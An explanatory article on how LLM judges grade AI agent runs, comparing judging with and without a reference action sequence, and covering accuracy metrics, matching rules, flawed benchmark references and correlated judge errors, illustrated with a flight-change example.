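# Reference action sequences and LLM judges of AI agents: what ground truth adds, and whether it sets an upper bound

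## How a language model grades an agent's run, with and without a reference

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to other software so that it can act as well as write. A person gives the agent a goal. The agent picks a step, carries it out, looks at the result and picks the next one, until it decides that it has finished. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, an Apple test for agents that work from images, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted about 28 steps per task for GPT-5.4 and about 50 for a Qwen model. Few teams can afford to pay people to read thousands of records this long, so developers often give them to another LLM, called an LLM judge, and ask it whether the agent did the job. Sometimes the judge also gets a list of steps already known to solve the task. It is harder than it seems to determine how much this list helps, and whether it always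 does.

Some vocabulary first. An agent acts through tools, which are functions that a programmer has made available to it: search for flights, look up an order, issue a refund. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, the details that the tool needs in order to work. Hartmann and Koller (2024), in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, divide agents' goals into answering a question and bringing the world into a certain state, and tool calls serve both. An agent run is the full record of one attempt at a task: the messages, the tool calls, what each call returned and the final reply. Many papers say "trajectory" instead. For agents that browse the web, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, write a run as

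$$o_1, (r_1, a_1), o_2, (r_2, a_2), \dots, o_n$$

where each $o$ is what the agent observes, each $a$ is an action and each $r$ is the agent's stated reason for it. A judge takes the goal and the run and returns a verdict.

### One flight change, two prompts

Suppose an airline runs an agent with three tools, and a customer asks it to move her Friday flight to Saturday morning. The airline's policy requires the agent to check the fare rules before any change, because the cheapest tickets do not allow one. A correct run might contain these calls:

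1. `get_booking(code="K7Q2M")`, which returns a Friday flight on a standard fare
2. `get_fare_rules(fare="standard")`, which returns "changes allowed, no fee"
3. `change_flight(code="K7Q2M", new_flight="214", day="Saturday")`, which returns a confirmation

The agent then tells the customer that she is on flight 214 on Saturday.

Suppose that in another run the agent skips the second call. The fare happens to allow changes, so the final booking and the reply are identical to those in the first run. The agent still broke the policy, and with a cheaper ticket it would have made a change that the airline forbids. A judge that reads only the request and the final reply can't tell the two runs apart, so it has to see the calls as well. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) builds a simulated support desk around cases like this, such as one where the agent refunds the right amount without the required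 eligibility check.

Without a reference, the judge's prompt contains the customer's request, the run, some instructions and usually a description of the tools or the policy. A simple example from *AJ-Bench* (2026) includes the agent's instruction and the run, tells the judge to be impartial and look for errors and failures, and asks for an explanation followed by a verdict of true or false. It doesn't describe what a good run would look like. With a prompt like this, a judge grading the flight change must work out for itself that the fare rules mattered.

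With a reference, the prompt also contains a reference action sequence, an ordered list of tool calls known to solve the task. Here that would be the three calls above. The judge can compare the run with the list and see that the second call is missing. It still has to decide whether the omission is a mistake, since a reference is usually only one of several sequences that would work.

LangChain's *AgentEvals*, an off-the-shelf package for testing agents, supports both settings. In its worked example, a user asks for the weather in San Francisco, and the agent calls a weather tool with the argument "SF" and reports 80 degrees and sun. The judge passes the run either way. Without a reference, its comments describe a sensible progression from request to tool call to answer. When given a reference, its comments mention that the reference has "San Francisco" where the run has "SF", but treat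 the difference as harmless. This is only one toy example, but it shows how a reference can change the judge's job from working out what should have happened to comparing two lists.

For a fair test, the same judge should grade the same runs under both prompts, with the reference as the only difference. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) come close to this on a large scale in *AgentJudgeBench*, a ServiceNow study. They describe their two prompts as identical except for a block of expected tool calls, but the prompts they print differ a little more. The prompt with the reference includes the instruction "Assume the programmatic judge is the ground truth", while the one without it counts any tool that plausibly helps as valid. Some of the gap between the two settings may therefore come from the wording. The agents in the study also only write out a list of planned calls and never see a result,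 so each run contains less than the flight-change record above.

### What to check the judge against

A judge's verdict can be wrong, so somebody has to grade the judge, and for that they need ground truth: the facts that settle whether a run was correct. (Papers often use the phrase for the reference sequence itself. Verma and colleagues do, when they call their settings "with" and "without" ground truth.)

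Human labels are the most direct source of ground truth. Lù and colleagues had six experts review 1,302 runs by web agents and record whether each one achieved its goal. A second annotator reviewed some of these runs and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time. A judge that matches the labels about that often is doing about as well as another expert would, which puts a soft limit on what we can learn from such labels.

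A programmatic scorer, which is fixed code that compares a run or its outcome with what the task's author expected, is cheaper. It gives the same result every time, which is why Verma and colleagues used one as the yardstick for 321,648 pairs of verdicts. But it is rigid and can fail correct answers, so a judge that disagrees with it is sometimes right. In one task that Lù and colleagues examined, a user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that correctly names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails, because the code accepts only the park's name. Across their collection, the official scorers passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. The scorer of Verma and colleagues did better when they compared it with a human annotator on 120 records. The two agreed 92.7% of the time overall, but 82.5% on whether the calls had the right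 arguments, because the annotator accepted harmless extra ones.

When a task changes something, code can also check the end state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test with simulated retail and airline customers, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in. For the flight change, the code would check that the customer is on flight 214 on Saturday and that nothing else has changed. It would ignore how the agent got there, which is useful when many routes are valid but a weakness when the policy restricts the route. The run that skipped the fare rules would pass, for example. Yao and colleagues point out that a matching end state may be necessary for success but not sufficient, since an agent could process a return that the customer never confirmed.

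The expected end state can itself depend on a reference sequence. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the expected state comes from a reference execution. Someone ran a correct sequence of actions and saved the resulting database, so the scorer uses the reference even when the judge isn't given it.

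Mohammadi avoids labelling runs by hand. A script produces runs that are correct by design, and a program then copies them and breaks one step in each copy, so every label is exact. However, the faults are artificial, and their mix differs from the mix a real agent produces.

### Measures of a judge's accuracy

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of runs on which the judge and the ground truth give the same verdict. Agreement is seriously misleading when most runs are correct, because a judge that passes every run will still score high.

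Suppose 90 of 100 flight-change runs are correct. One judge passes every run without reading any. Another reads the runs, passes 81 of the 90 correct ones and fails 8 of the 10 incorrect ones.

| | Passes everything | Reads the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 89% |
| False fail rate | 0% | 10% |
| False pass rate | 100% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

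The first judge has the higher agreement even though it never looks at the runs. Its failure shows up when the two kinds of error are measured separately. The false pass rate is the share of incorrect runs that a judge passes, and the false fail rate is the share of correct runs that it fails. The first judge passes every incorrect run, so its false pass rate is 100%, while the second passes 2 of the 10 incorrect runs, a rate of 20%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct runs passed and the share of incorrect runs failed, so it gives both groups equal weight regardless of how many runs each contains.

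The same thing happens in reverse. In Mohammadi's experiment, a small judge with 8 billion parameters could not tell faulty runs from clean ones, since it flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean ones. Its agreement with the labels still works out at about 74%, because three quarters of the runs were faulty.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the usual formula,

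$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if the two sides voted independently, each at its own usual rate. The judge that reads the runs passes 83 of them in all. By luck alone it would agree with the truth on 0.90 × 0.83 of the runs by passing and on 0.10 × 0.17 by failing, which adds up to 0.764. Its kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Adjectives for the values in between are unreliable: *AdversaBench* calls 0.6 to 0.8 moderate, while Verma and colleagues call anything from 0.6 upward substantial.

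The correction for chance can be large. In the Apple study, Ma and colleagues report that their judge agrees with the majority of three experts 86% of the time, for a kappa of 0.709. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, which asks for comparisons of chatbot answers. The best of them had almost the same agreement, 85%, but a kappa of only 0.511. The kappas differ because the agreement expected by chance, calculated from these figures, is about 52% in the Apple study and about 69% on MT-Bench.

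Kappa, however, depends on the mix of correct and incorrect runs. If the second judge graded 50 of each with the same error rates, its kappa would rise from 0.53 to 0.70, while its agreement would drop from 89% to 85%. Its balanced accuracy would stay at 85%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues on these grounds that kappa is the wrong tool for choosing a judge when the truth is known, since it was designed to compare two annotators when neither is the authority. That seems right, but kappa is still common enough that readers of this literature need to understand it.

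Some judges give a score instead of a pass or a fail. For these, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines as the chance that a random correct case scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. If three correct runs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two incorrect runs score 0.6 and 0.3, the correct run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does giving every run the same score. The AUC does not depend on how many correct runs there are, but it can still mislead. Easy tasks produce more correct runs, so a judge that scores only how easy the task looks will beat 0.5 without reading the answers. Chen and colleagues therefore compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

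Verma and colleagues measure a graded form of agreement called alignment. Their judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, and the programmatic scorer gives a number between 0 and 1. Alignment is 1 minus the gap between the two scores, averaged and written as a percentage. If the scorer gives 0.67 for covering the request and the judge gives 0.5, that criterion counts 0.83. Alignment has the same weakness as plain agreement, because a judge that gives 1s will score well where most plans are good.

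### Where the verdicts go

How much each kind of error matters depends on what the judge is used for. In benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing agents, the judge's verdicts determine the published success rate. Ma and colleagues rely on an LLM judge for their main figure and also check the end state.

Faults are usually rare in monitoring, where the judge watches a working agent and raises an alarm when it detects one. Mohammadi considers the case where 5% of runs are faulty. If a judge reads only the reply and wrongly flags a third of clean runs, about 9 of every 100 alarms would be correct. The same model flagged none of the 100 clean runs when it was shown the whole run and told to check each step. But 100 runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 3.6%, and at that rate just over half of its alarms would be correct.

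Judges also help train agents, either by picking out successful runs for an agent to learn from or by providing the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). False passes are the harmful errors here, because the agent learns from failures labeled as successes. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges built on models from 2024 and early 2025. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it passed had actually failed.

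Better judges would help in all of these uses, and giving a judge a reference sequence, which shows one correct way to do the task, seems like the most direct way to improve it. The reference lift measures this improvement as the judge's accuracy with the reference minus its accuracy without it. A judge that goes from 80% to 86% has a lift of 6 points. Some studies treat the accuracy with the reference as an upper bound on what the judge could achieve. Verma and colleagues note that most deployments have no reference, so users of a judge get the lower accuracy.

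## A reference sequence is one correct path among several

Papers on LLM judges use "ground truth" for three different things. For any task there is a set of acceptable runs, $A$, which contains every run that does what the user asked without breaking a rule. It is usually too large for anyone to list. A reference sequence consists of the calls from one run in $A$ that somebody did write down. And each run $t$ that an agent produces has a label, which records whether the run is in the set:

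$$y(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \in A \\ 0 & \text{if } t \notin A \end{cases}$$

A reference gives a judge one example of an acceptable run. To label a run that differs from it, the judge still has to infer from the task which other runs are acceptable.

Similarity to the reference can't show whether a run is correct. In the flight-change example, suppose the customer mentions her standard fare in her first message. The agent could then read the fare rules before it looks up the booking. It could also read the rules for flexible fares, in case she wants to upgrade. Both runs are acceptable, although the second adds a call to the reference. The run that skips the fare rules also differs from the reference by only one call, but it is not acceptable.

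A reference proves that the task has a solution. *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under constraints, relies on this. It uses a language model to add constraints to existing tasks, and gives the model correct example runs so that it can keep the new tasks solvable. The prompt includes a warning not to treat these runs as the only correct answer.

How far correct runs stray from a reference depends on the task. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) measured this for an agent that follows written directions through a building, where the reference is a path. Most of the agent's 244 successful runs stayed close to the path, with a median agreement of about 90%, but 22 of them (9%) scored below 50%. In one, the agent stopped 0.7 metres from the goal after a detour back to the kitchen. A scorer that required the reference path would have failed those 22 runs. The 9% may not carry over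 to agents that call tools.

Some studies label steps by comparing them with the reference. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) counts a step as an error unless the agent's calls match the benchmark's reference in number, order, tools and arguments. An unnecessary call after the end of the reference is therefore an error by definition, even if it does no harm. These labels are exact and easy to produce, but they show whether a run matches the reference, not whether it is in $A$.

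### What a reference can fix

A reference can specify a sequence of actions, milestones (events that every correct run must contain), the end state or the final answer. The table lists these from most to least restrictive.

| Kind of reference | For the flight change | Exposes the skipped fare check? |
|---|---|---|
| Action sequence | The three calls, in order | Yes |
| Milestones | The agent reads the fare rules before it changes the flight | Yes |
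| End state | The customer is on flight 214 on Saturday and nothing else has changed | No |
| Final answer | The reply gives flight 214 on Saturday | No |

Each step down the table allows more correct routes but also more incorrect ones. A check of only the final answer could pass an agent that told the customer it had moved her flight when it had not.

Benchmarks often combine these kinds. According to Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of ready-made tests, an agent succeeds at a telecom task in τ²-bench only if it makes all the tool calls correctly and reaches the desired end state.

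An end state can itself fix too much. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, audited four tool-calling benchmarks and found that one of them, BFCL v4, sometimes compared whole objects when only a few fields mattered. It failed some runs over punctuation. Their own alternative, Tool-Veritas, checks a list of separate facts about the state $s$, such as whether a record has its new value:

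$$C(s) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[g_j(s) = 1]$$

Each $g_j$ is one required fact, and the product is 1 only if all $m$ of them hold. A run can vary in anything the list leaves out. In 420 runs by six models, Tool-Veritas agreed with experts 95.5% of the time. All 19 disagreements were runs that the experts accepted and Tool-Veritas rejected, so even checks written with this problem in mind were a little too narrow.

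### Rules for matching a run to a sequence

Code that compares a run with a reference sequence needs a rule for what counts as a match. LangChain's package has four. Strict matching requires the same calls in the same order, while unordered matching accepts them in any order. Superset matching requires every call in the reference but allows extra ones. Subset matching lets the agent skip calls in the reference but not add others. By default, two calls match only if their arguments are equal, so "SF" would not match "San Francisco", though the user can relax this.

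Here is how the rules would grade six versions of the flight change:

| Run | Correct? | Strict | Unordered | Superset | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reads the fare rules, then the booking | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Also reads the rules for flexible fares | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Skips the fare rules | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
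| Reads the fare rules after the change | No | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Also changes a booking she never mentioned | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

No rule judges all six runs correctly. Strict matching never passes an incorrect run here, but it fails two correct ones. Superset matching passes all the correct runs, but it also passes one in which the agent changed someone's travel plans without being asked. LangChain suggests strict matching where a policy lookup must come before an action, and unordered matching where an agent has to look up several things, such as the weather and events in a city. The flight change needs some of each, because the fare check must come before the change but can come before or after the booking lookup. None of the four rules can express that.

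### Four partial scores

A scorer can also give partial credit. Verma and colleagues compute four scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent's $n$ calls use the tools $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and the reference's $L$ calls use $r_1, \dots, r_L$. Let $U$ be the set of tools the agent used and $R$ the set of tools in the reference.

Tool selection takes off points for the $d$ tools that are in one set but not in the other:

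$$p^{\text{tool}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{|R|}\right)$$

Parameter structure looks at the names of the arguments in each call. Call $i$ gets $s_i = 1$ if the names are exactly those in the reference's call to the same tool, 0.5 if they are all there along with extra ones, and 0 if any is missing or the tool isn't in the reference. The score is the average:

$$p^{\text{param}} = \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_n}{n}$$

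Sequence accuracy compares the two lists position by position:

$$p^{\text{seq}} = \frac{\text{number of positions } i \text{ where } a_i = r_i}{L}$$

Query coverage is the share of the expected tools that the agent used, ignoring extras:

$$p^{\text{cov}} = \frac{|U \cap R|}{|R|}$$

Empty lists have special cases. For example, coverage is 1 when the reference contains no calls.

The run that skips the fare rules omits one of the three expected tools, so it scores 0.67 on both tool selection and coverage. Its two calls have the right argument names, so it scores 1 on parameter structure. Only the first position matches the reference, so sequence accuracy is 0.33.

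Other runs get less reasonable scores. If the agent first reads the rules for flexible fares and then follows the reference exactly, the extra call moves every later call one place along, so no position matches and sequence accuracy is 0. An agent that moves the customer to Sunday instead of Saturday gets full marks on all four scores, because the formulas don't use argument values. Verma and colleagues leave these values out because their agents plan without seeing any results, so many values can only be placeholders. But this means their scorer grades only the outline of a plan, and a judge's agreement with it doesn't show that the judge can spot a wrong date.

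The published scores don't always follow the formulas, either. In a power grid case study in the paper, an agent uses both expected tools and one more. The coverage formula gives 1, but the paper reports 0.67 and explains the lower score as a penalty for the extra call.

### Two calls in the other order

The paper works through one record in full, which shows how poorly the sequence score can reflect whether a plan works. A user who usually makes five transactions and spends $312.50 a day wants to know how abnormal a $184.73 purchase is. The reference calls one tool to measure how unusual the timing is, a second to do the same for the amount, and a third to combine the two results. Llama-3.3-70B chose the same three tools but put the amount before the timing. Neither of those calls depends on the other's result, so the plan works just as well.

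Tool selection, parameter structure and coverage all score 1. Sequence accuracy is 0.33 because only the last call is in its expected position. The judge, QwQ-32B, gave full marks on everything, with and without the reference. Its stated reason was that the plan calculates the individual deviations first and then combines them.

For this record, the judge's alignment with the scorer is 83.3%. The judge would have looked more accurate if it had marked down the order of this working plan, since its alignment would have risen to 95.8% with an order score of 0.5 and to 91.7% with a score of 0.

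Verma and colleagues describe the disagreement as a real ambiguity in what "sequence accuracy" should mean, but the user gets the same answer from either order. If $k$ independent calls feed into a final one, there are $k!$ correct orders, and the reference lists only one. A fairer scorer would check the order only where one call depends on another. The benchmark seems well suited to this, since each record is built around a pattern of dependencies. In 27.5% of the records, the pattern is the one in this example, where a later call combines separate results.

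It is hard to tell how often the problem arises. The annotator who checked the scorer on 120 records rejected only three of the sequence scores, but had seen both the reference and the score before answering, which probably made it easier to agree. The same annotator rejected nine of the tool-selection scores, some because of mismatches that a rule about order would not fix, where the agent had chosen a differently named tool that did the same job, such as `assess_jurisdictional_limits` in place of `validate_jurisdictional_limits`.

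### How judges treat a different correct route

An LLM judge should have an advantage over fixed code here, since it can read an unfamiliar plan and consider whether it would work. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on plans that people had already graded, comparing 54 correct plans that took a different route from the reference with 213 correct plans that followed it. The judges could see the reference in both cases. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

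| Judge | Different route (54 plans) | Reference route (213 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 90.1% |

All of these plans are correct, so any plan a judge fails is a false fail. Gemini 3 Pro failed 4 of the 54 plans that left the reference route and 4 of the 213 that followed it. The higher failure rate on different routes suggests a penalty for leaving the reference, but it rests on only four plans, and GPT-5 did better on the different routes than on the reference ones. The safest reading is that these judges accept most alternatives.

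The comparison can't reveal false passes, though, because it contains no incorrect plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does well in the table, but it agreed with human graders on only 78.6% of the full set of 720 correct and incorrect plans.

The judges' instructions also favoured alternatives. The prompt for grading single steps describes the reference as "just ONE possible correct solution". The prompt for whole plans tells the judge to check whether a plan would solve the task, not how similar it is to the example. A departure from the reference counts as a logic error only if it causes an actual defect, such as using a result that the agent doesn't have yet. All three judges had these instructions, so it isn't clear how much of their tolerance came from the wording. By contrast, Verma and colleagues' instruction to trust the programmatic scorer discourages judges from accepting alternatives.

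### When the reference is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the reference is in $A$, but published references sometimes aren't. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks, and the experts rejected 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5%. The rate ranged from 9.8% on τ²-bench to 30.5% on LiveMCPBench, where an LLM judge gives the verdicts. Only some of the rejected verdicts were due to wrong references. Others were due to overly strict comparisons or mistakes by LLM judges, and the paper doesn't count these causes separately.

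One of the τ²-bench cases has a reference that is clearly wrong. A customer asks an agent to cancel two reservations and tell her the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The two remaining flights cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. All five expected calls match, and so does the database. The run fails because the reply doesn't contain "1628", a total that includes the flights she is cancelling. A judge that trusted this reference would fail a correct run, and if the label came from the same reference, the judge's verdict would be scored as correct.

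Scoring can also pass a run that should fail. In another task, a user asks to return two orders, and the agent hands the conversation to a human without returning anything. The run passes because the expected database is the unchanged one. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, found that small models such as Qwen3.5-4B scored substantially lower once empty and malformed outputs counted as failures. Strong models scored substantially higher on the tasks that needed repair once they were fixed, because no agent could have passed the invalid ones.

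The original airline tasks in τ-bench seem to be the worst affected. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for them lists known problems in 24 of the 50, including incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton leaves these tasks out of its main results. Anyone who gave a judge all 50 references would have taken nearly half of them from tasks with known problems, though the reference itself was not always at fault.

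Replaying a reference sequence catches only some of its mistakes. A replay can confirm that the calls execute and lead to a certain state, but not that the customer wanted that state. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on emotional customers, replayed its reference sequences automatically and reviewed all 580 tasks by hand. The manual review found 101 tasks that needed correction.

A correct reference can still come with checks that are too loose. *Veritas* (2026) mechanically altered the reference actions for airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench and ran the results. The official checks rejected none of the runs that were equivalent to the reference, but on average they caught only 53% of a task's near-misses. The checks may still reject other correct runs, because runs made by altering the reference tend to resemble it, and an agent may find a route that nobody thought of. In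 a similar test on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 variants of the reference solutions. Ten of those 44 did not meet all the task's requirements, but the other 34 did, which is more evidence that a reference is only one of several solutions.

When a test is narrower than its task, a benchmark's maintainers can change either one. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a revision of 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 16 of the revised tasks, the tests didn't match the instructions. In an earlier repair, the company Z.ai had rewritten such instructions to state what the test expected, which narrows the task to fit the test and gives away part of the solution. The newer revision more often relaxed the test so that any correct solution would pass.

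Sierra, which maintains τ²-bench, released τ³-bench in March 2026 with more than 75 further task fixes. The reference for a given task may therefore differ between releases, and a judge that relies on it may give a different verdict.

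## What a judge relies on when it has no reference

Without a reference, a judge has to decide for itself what a correct run looks like. Chen and colleagues argue that grading then amounts to solving the task again. The judge works out its own answer and passes the agent's if the two agree, so its ability to solve the task limits how well it can grade.

Some systems improve an agent by rewriting its instructions and keeping a rewrite only if the agent's answers get better. Code usually checks those answers against an answer key. Chen and colleagues wanted to know when an LLM judge could replace this check for tasks that have no key.

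### The re-solving model

Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers and only one is correct. The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. The judge forms its own answer, which is correct with probability $c$ and doesn't depend on the agent's answer.
2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the $k-1$ wrong answers.
3. The judge passes the agent's answer if it matches its own and fails it otherwise.

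If the agent is right, the judge passes the answer only when the judge is also right, which happens with probability $t = c$. If the agent is wrong, the judge passes the answer only when the judge makes the same mistake. The judge is wrong with probability $1-c$ and, when wrong, picks the agent's answer one time in $k-1$, so its false pass rate is $f = (1-c)/(k-1)$.

Ties count half in the AUC, so for a judge that only passes or fails,

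$$\text{AUC} = t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + t - f)$$

Substituting the two rates gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

| Judge's chance of solving the task | Possible answers | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 70% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |
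| 0.7 | Free text | 70% | About 0% | 0.85 |

A judge that can only guess has $c = 1/k$, and its verdicts carry no information about whether an answer is correct. Free-text answers help because two wrong answers rarely match, so the judge seldom passes a wrong answer by making the same mistake. It still fails 30% of the correct answers, because it gets those questions wrong itself.

Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper bound. Random noise in the scores and mistakes that the judge and the agent share both move the AUC towards 0.5.

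### When the judge makes the agent's mistakes

Let $\rho$ be the share of the agent's wrong answers that the judge endorses. The formula becomes

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - \rho)$$

With $c = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.4$, the AUC is (1 + 0.7 − 0.4)/2 = 0.65, whatever the number of possible answers. If $\rho$ reaches 0.7, the judge is no better than chance, even though it solves most of the questions.

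A $\rho$ of 0.4 violates the first assumption as well as the second. A judge that is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the agent, can't endorse more than 30% of the agent's wrong answers. To reach 40%, it must be wrong more often on the questions the agent gets wrong, and $c$ must then mean its accuracy on the questions the agent gets right. For instance, the judge could get two thirds of the agent's failed questions wrong and choose the same wrong answer as the agent on 60% of that two thirds.

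The 60% figure is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the key for the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same family as the model used as the key.

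A model is therefore a poor judge of its own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had models accept or reject answers on nine benchmarks and measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a different model family. Models that solved problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

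Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. The nine-judge panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is worth about 3.5 independent judges and finds that mixing model families or prompt styles doesn't remove the shared errors.

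### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Chen and colleagues had Claude Haiku answer three kinds of questions while an optimizer revised its instructions. The judge's scores did not affect which revisions were kept. The test used 210 answers to research mathematics questions with five options, 360 free-text answers to factual questions, and 198 answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. They estimated $c$ by having the judge answer the questions itself, counting any attempt that ran out of space as a failure.

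| Questions | Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Ceiling from the formula | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual | Claude Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual | Claude Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Claude Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Claude Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

The first three rows are the cleanest test because they compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and all three stay below the ceiling. On GPQA-Diamond, the agent answered each question only once, so differences in difficulty between questions may have inflated the AUCs and lifted Haiku above its ceiling. Seeing the agent's answer may also have helped Haiku solve the question, in which case 0.540 understates its competence as a judge.

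Judging well depends on more than being able to answer the questions. Haiku solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet but was the worse judge. It was also grading answers from its own model, so shared errors are a likely reason. If they explain the whole shortfall, Haiku endorsed over a third of the wrong answers and Sonnet about a tenth. The paper doesn't test this, and noisy scores could have the same effect.

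Four more judges, from DeepSeek, Qwen and Xiaomi, showed a similar pattern. They solved 8% to 21% of the mathematics questions, with AUCs from 0.31 to 0.57, and 33% to 80% of the factual questions, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.80. However, these AUCs compare answers across different questions, which makes the factual ones too high. Qwen-7B solved 33% of the factual questions and had an AUC of 0.77, well above its ceiling of about 0.67. In the main experiment, differences in question difficulty added 0.12 to Sonnet's AUC on factual questions, roughly enough to explain the excess.

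Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute for measuring $c$. Sonnet scored 84.0% on the GPQA-Diamond questions for which it finished an answer, but 62.6% when unfinished attempts counted as wrong. It scored 54.7% on a similar set of questions that were less likely to be in its training data.

Chen and colleagues then let judges decide which revisions to keep, in a small test with two or three repetitions. On factual questions, a judge with an AUC of 0.735 accepted no harmful revisions but had a false rejection rate of 44%, while one with an AUC of 0.62 had a false acceptance rate of 33%. However, the agent ended at 82.5% accuracy with the better judge and 84.2% with the weaker one, compared with 87.5% from accepting revisions at random and 90.8% from checking them against the answer key. On mathematics, a judge with an AUC of 0.425 left the agent at 23.8%, clearly worse than the 35.0%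 from random acceptance. The AUC seems to predict the kind of mistake a judge will make better than the agent's final accuracy.

None of this directly shows that judges solve the task themselves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined the written reasoning of 15 models and found that judges tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the answer they were judging. When judges wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. Mistakes in the judge's own solution may therefore explain many of these wrong rejections, but not most of them.

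The same study found that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on which model wrote the answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. Strong models more often make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to detect.

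### What an agent run adds

Checking can be easier than solving in less obvious cases too. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. They judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that passed every step would have had equal shares, so the models must have caught some of their own errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also describes models as better at verifying a fact than at producing it.

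Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their model to questions with a single answer, graded without a rubric or outside evidence. Most agent runs don't meet these conditions.

In the flight change example, if the customer has already named her fare, the agent can look up the booking before or after the fare rules. A judge that always solves the task and picks each order half the time would fail half of the correct runs if it passed only those that matched its own. Its AUC could not exceed (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. With three calls in any order, there are six correct sequences, and the limit drops to 0.58. Such low limits make no sense for a judge that never gets the task wrong. A useful judge has to check whether a run works, even if the judge would have done it differently.

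The run also contains evidence that the judge didn't have to produce. In the flight change, the fare-rules tool returned "changes allowed, no fee". A judge that knows nothing about this airline can see from that result that the change was permitted. If the agent never made the call, the judge can see that too.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much evidence of this kind helps judges assess text that a language model has written from a source. They ran the same three judges with and without the source material. On a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. In one example from another benchmark,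 an assistant tells a user that the passages it retrieved don't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The answer looks careful, and without the passages the judge accepted it all three times. When shown them, it found a price range in the first one.

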